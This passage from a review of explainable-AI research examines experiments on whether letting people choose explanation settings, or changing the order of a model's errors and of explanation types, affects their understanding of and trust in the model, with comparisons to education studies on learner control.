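F compares the differences between the groups with the variation inside them, so a value near or below 1 is no evidence of a real difference. The exploration score is the number of data points a student selected plus the number of sets of counterfactuals they requested.

Students who chose their own settings explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings but did not understand the model any better. They were also the most frustrated. Mental demand was significantly lower in the fixed-settings group than in either of the other two.

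Comparing the group that chose its own settings with the group given random ones best separates the effect of control from that of variety, because both groups saw counterfactuals from changing settings. The group that chose its own settings was far more frustrated (d of about 1.7, recalculated from the published averages and standard deviations). The random group reported the least frustration of all, so changing settings did not by themselves frustrate people. The effort of operating the sliders is a more likely cause.

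Some of that effort may come from these particular sliders. The article describes their direction inconsistently. In one passage, a higher setting makes a feature less likely to change. In another, the highest setting gives a weight close to zero, which would make the feature more likely to change. If students received equally unclear instructions, a better-designed panel might have frustrated them less.

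Students who chose their own settings excluded features more than twice as often as the random procedure did (33% of the settings compared with 14%, p = 0.034). Kölmel and colleagues think they did this to simplify the task. Students with random settings requested the most sets for each data point, perhaps because they were trying to work out why the software had picked those settings.

Self-rated understanding was highest in the group with the least control, another case in which people's ratings did not follow their test scores. Kölmel and colleagues link this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand complex systems better than they do. Students who never saw the settings change may have had fewer reasons to doubt what they had learned.

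### Could 64 people reveal a moderate effect?

Kölmel and colleagues had only 21 or 22 students per group, so they would probably have missed a moderate effect (d = 0.5). With two groups of this size, the chance of detecting one at the 5% level is a little over one in three. Raising that chance to the usual target of 80% would take about 64 students per group. With the groups they had, the effect would need to be about d = 0.9 to reach that target.

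The results are more informative than this calculation. On the understanding test, the group that chose its own settings scored 0.30 points lower than the group with fixed settings. The 95% confidence interval, recalculated from the published figures, runs from about 1.2 points lower to 0.6 points higher, or from d = −0.8 to d = 0.4. For the comparison with random settings, the interval runs from about 1.3 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

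A large benefit of control is therefore unlikely in this task, but a small benefit or noticeable harm remains possible. The advantage in the menu experiment was roughly d = 0.55, just outside this range. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the menu experiment's estimate was uncertain and its participants controlled something else.

The test may also have been too easy to separate the groups. Average scores were between seven and eight out of ten, and Kölmel and colleagues acknowledge that the model was simpler than most in real use. With five features and 30 minutes, students could perhaps learn the main rules with any settings. Being able to exclude most features might help with a model that has 30 of them, but students would also have more sliders to manage.

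The groups also differed in the information they could get. Every group could request unlimited counterfactuals, but students with fixed settings could not ask what would happen if B had to stay the same. Students who chose their own settings could, and they also viewed more sets. Both differences should have helped them, so their lack of an advantage is harder to dismiss. A yoked group, in which each student received the slider settings another student had chosen, would have isolated the effect of choosing better than random settings did.

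The experiment used only counterfactual explanations. Students controlled how the software searched for them but could not follow one with an attribution or a what-if profile. The result is evidence against giving beginners a panel of technical settings. A physician who decides which question to ask next has a different kind of control, which may be much less work than adjusting weights.

### Choosing in human learning

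Education research has a longer record of separating choice from content. *Do it yourself* (2025), a paper on learning concepts, explains why choosing might help. People who make their own choices may think harder about how a problem is structured and connect the answers to what they already know, which helps them remember. Feeling in control may also motivate them. Even choices that don't affect what happens next increase activity in a brain system that influences memory.

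But there is also a good argument that evidence is just as informative when someone else collects it, as long as that person tests the learner's own ideas or better ones. A knowledgeable teacher may well pick more informative examples than a beginner, so an expert's drill-down sequence could beat one that a novice chooses.

Yoked experiments have had mixed results:

- In *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants’ Novel Word Learning* (2025), infants aged 20 to 23 months used their gaze to choose which object they would hear named. Other infants heard the names in a random order or in an order that another infant had produced. Choosing brought no advantage.
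- In *Word learning from a tablet app* (2020), some toddlers chose which objects to hear named, while yoked toddlers got the same sequence, content and exposure time. The toddlers who did not choose learned better.
- In *Age-related impairments in active learning and strategic visual exploration* (2014), 20 older adults recognised objects better after controlling a viewing window themselves than after watching it follow another person's movements (p = 0.028). They did not remember the objects' locations significantly better (p = 0.216).

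According to the published statistics, choosing improved recognition of objects by about half a standard deviation, so it can have a moderate effect in some tasks. But remembering an object is very different from working out how a model behaves, and infants and physicians differ in ways other than age. These studies mainly show that choosing does not necessarily help when the content is the same.

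Educational software is a closer comparison, because learners have to understand something and can often decide what to look at next. Clearinghouse Unterricht's *Ist Lernsoftware wirklich effektiver, wenn SchülerInnen den Lernprozess selbst in die Hand* (2017) reviews a meta-analysis by Karich, Burns and Maki (2014) for teachers. The meta-analysis combined the results of 18 studies from 1996 to 2012, with 3,618 learners in total, and compared software that learners controlled with software that controlled the lesson itself.

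The average effect was g = 0.05 and not statistically significant. Hedges' g is d corrected for small samples. If scores follow a normal curve, g = 0.05 means that a randomly chosen learner with control would outscore one without it 51% of the time. The corresponding figure for the menu experiment was 65%.

| Group of studies | Effect of learner control (g) |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | −0.03 |
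| Science | 0.00 |
| Computing and technology | −0.08 |
| Social studies and history | 0.42 |
| Comprehensive programs | 0.46 |

Choice may help in comprehensive programs, which combine instruction, practice and review for several skills, because learners can go straight to the skill they lack, but Karich and colleagues could not establish this. The figure for social studies and history comes from only two studies. When researchers divide 18 studies in so many ways, a few groups may look promising by chance.

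Earlier work found similar results. *A Meta-Analysis of Learner Control In Computer-Based Learning Environments*, which covers experiments from when the Apple II was the most common machine in such research, found that more learner control lowered achievement by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to matter in practice. Education Week (2014) quotes Karich and colleagues' conclusion that the effects of control are "neither powerful nor consistent".

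An average effect near zero could still hide benefits for some learners and harm for others. Clearinghouse Unterricht notes that Karich and colleagues did not test how much the effects varied between studies. They also counted software as learner-controlled if learners decided at least one thing, such as the pace, the order, or the number of exercises. Choosing when to turn the page may have a different effect from choosing what to study next.

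Prior knowledge is one likely reason for such variation. Clearinghouse Unterricht describes a 2008 study by Kopcha and Sullivan in which fifth and sixth graders practised adding and subtracting integers. Only some could skip examples and exercises. Pupils who already knew more were better at judging which version would suit them. Pupils who knew less learned most when they could not skip anything.

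For explanations, this suggests giving beginners a set path and letting experienced readers leave it. That fits the audit of the bird classifier, where some practitioners without a background in computer vision did not know where to start. But a physician knows a lot about medicine and perhaps little about the explanations. She may know which blood value looks suspicious but not which chart would help her check it. School experiments can't show which kind of knowledge matters more here.

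### The order of right and wrong predictions

Researchers can also give everyone the same material and change only its order. They can reorder the cases, so that one physician sees the model's mistakes on her first day and another sees them in her second month. They can also reorder the explanation types for a single case, so that one physician sees the attribution before the what-if profile and another sees it after. Most experiments on order have reordered the cases.

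Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, tested whether first impressions of a system last. Participants checked whether a kitchen's staff were following a set of rules by searching cooking videos with a tool that recognised actions, objects and locations, such as someone washing a carrot in the sink. The tool recognised some things well and others badly, and each rule exposed either a strength or a weakness.

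Everyone checked the same rules, but some participants started with rules that revealed the tool's strengths and others with rules that revealed its weaknesses. Two of the four conditions also included explanations, which showed the relevant parts of each video, the activities detected there, and the tool's confidence.

People who saw the tool's strengths first made significantly more errors because they relied too much on its answers, but they also formed a more accurate picture of what it could do well. People who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors and relied more on themselves, but underestimated the tool.

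A better understanding of the tool thus accompanied worse decisions. Similarly, someone can be good at simulating a model but bad at detecting its errors. The finding suggests that if a hospital training session shows only the model's successes, physicians could learn what the model can do but still be poorly prepared to notice its errors.

Starting with the errors has its own risk. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether letting people debug an AI system would help them rely on it appropriately, and the results did not support the researchers' hypotheses. The researchers don't rule out that debugging can help, but they advise caution in presenting a system's weaknesses because people may become anchored to them and rely on the system too little.

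### When people correct the model

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) varied both the order of errors and whether people could correct them. Their 153 participants reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds. The researchers had drawn boxes on the photographs by hand and presented them as human faces detected by an AI system.

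For some participants, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90%. For others it fell by the same steps or stayed at 80%. Everyone saw 18 wrong results in total. In half the conditions, participants could delete wrong boxes and add missing ones, and were told that the system would learn from this. A 45-second pause between rounds simulated the update. In the other conditions, participants only marked each result as right or wrong.

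Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to trust the system more if it seemed to improve in response to their corrections. Instead, people who made corrections trusted it less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy rose. Fixing an error by hand may make it more memorable than marking it as wrong, but the experiment did not test this.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on the same question, with both objective and subjective feedback. When there was an objectively correct answer, trust and perceived accuracy again fell when people gave feedback, whether or not the system improved.

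These results are a reason for caution about interaction in general. A physician who can question or correct a model may come to trust it less, which is useful only if she had trusted it too much. Honeycutt and colleagues also measured impressions. Their participants could see the faces for themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would spot errors that are hard to see.

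### A larger test with 713 people

In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) set out to resolve the disagreement over order. According to their summary, Honeycutt and colleagues found no significant effect of order on trust, while Nourani and colleagues found clear effects on behaviour. In the kitchen study, however, participants chose which videos to inspect, so they did not all see the same mistakes, and they could not correct the tool.

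Pesenti and colleagues showed participants blurred photographs, each containing one face. As an explanation, a box marked the area that had supposedly led an image classifier to detect a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to the right place. The blur made some faces hard to find, which gave participants a reason to rely on the model.

In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 photographs each. The model's box was right in 60% of them for everyone, but the errors came mostly early for some participants, mostly late for others, and evenly throughout for the rest. The researchers measured how far each participant's final box overlapped with the real face (accuracy) and with the model's box (agreement). An overlap of 1 means a perfect match.

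| Timing of the model's errors | Accuracy | Agreement with wrong boxes, easy photographs | Agreement with wrong boxes, hard photographs | Rating of the model (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly early | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 3.06 |
| Even | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 3.11 |
| Mostly late | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 3.13 |

Overall accuracy was practically the same in all three groups. Order had a clear effect only when the photograph was hard and the model was wrong. In those cases, people who had seen many errors early agreed with the wrong box somewhat less (0.19 versus 0.24). This caution did not appear in their ratings of the model, so they may not have been aware of it.

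As in the kitchen study, early errors made people rely on the model less. But the effect is small, and everyone in a group saw the photographs in the same order. A quirk of one order, such as a very misleading photograph near the start, could produce a difference of this size.

In the second experiment, another 354 people completed two sessions of 40 photographs. The model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time in the first session. Participants then waited five seconds while it was supposedly updated with users' feedback. The second session was the same for everyone, with a model that was right 60% of the time.

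During the first session, people adjusted to what they saw, and average agreement ranged from 0.42 with the worst model to 0.70 with the best. In the second session, it was between 0.61 and 0.63 in every group. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. Hospitals might therefore benefit from telling physicians when they update a model, although the sessions were five seconds apart, a much shorter gap than any in hospital work.

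The samples were large enough to make these small effects informative. Before collecting data, Pesenti and colleagues calculated that 330 participants per experiment would give an 82% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect. They concluded that order is not a serious problem for systems that learn from people's corrections to explanations, and they kept that conclusion in the version published in conference proceedings in March 2026.

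Order could still do harm in medicine. A participant who looks hard enough at a blurred photograph can usually find the face, and then the model's record hardly matters. A physician can't look at a patient and see whether she will return within 30 days. Order mattered in the photographs only where the truth was hard to see, so it might matter more for predictions that nobody can check on the spot. This is a guess from one small difference, but it would also help explain why the kitchen study found more of an effect.

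### The order of explanation types

None of these experiments on first impressions shows whether an attribution should come before a what-if profile. Each varied only the order of right and wrong results, and used either one kind of explanation throughout or none.

In their 2024 paper on misreadings, Xuan and colleagues showed 200 participants four types of explanation in random order. Average scores for each explanation were similar wherever it appeared, and participants did not improve as they went along. Those who saw the model's structure first did not do consistently better afterwards, although that explanation contains the most information.

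This check tested whether order had distorted the main results, which Xuan and colleagues had designed the study to prevent. They presented each explanation as belonging to a different model, for a different disease and a different patient, and participants could not go back, so nothing they learned from one explanation could answer a question about the next. The check makes it unlikely that practice with the task or tiredness affected the scores, but it could not have revealed the benefit of a drill-down sequence, in which each explanation builds on the one before.

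Four explanations can also appear in 24 different orders, which leaves about eight participants per order. That would be too few to tell a good order from a bad one even if all the explanations had concerned the same patient.

Testing a drill-down sequence requires showing the same charts about the same prediction in different orders. For the man whose predicted kidney risk spikes within a narrow band of creatinine values, half the physicians could see the attribution first and half the what-if profile. Those who start with the attribution might accept creatinine as a sensible reason and then read the spike as confirmation. Those who start with the profile might find the spike odd because they haven't yet seen the attribution that makes the prediction look reasonable, or they might not understand the profile well until they know why creatinine matters. None of the experiments here made this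 comparison, and none randomly assigned people to either a fixed order of explanation types or an order they chose themselves.
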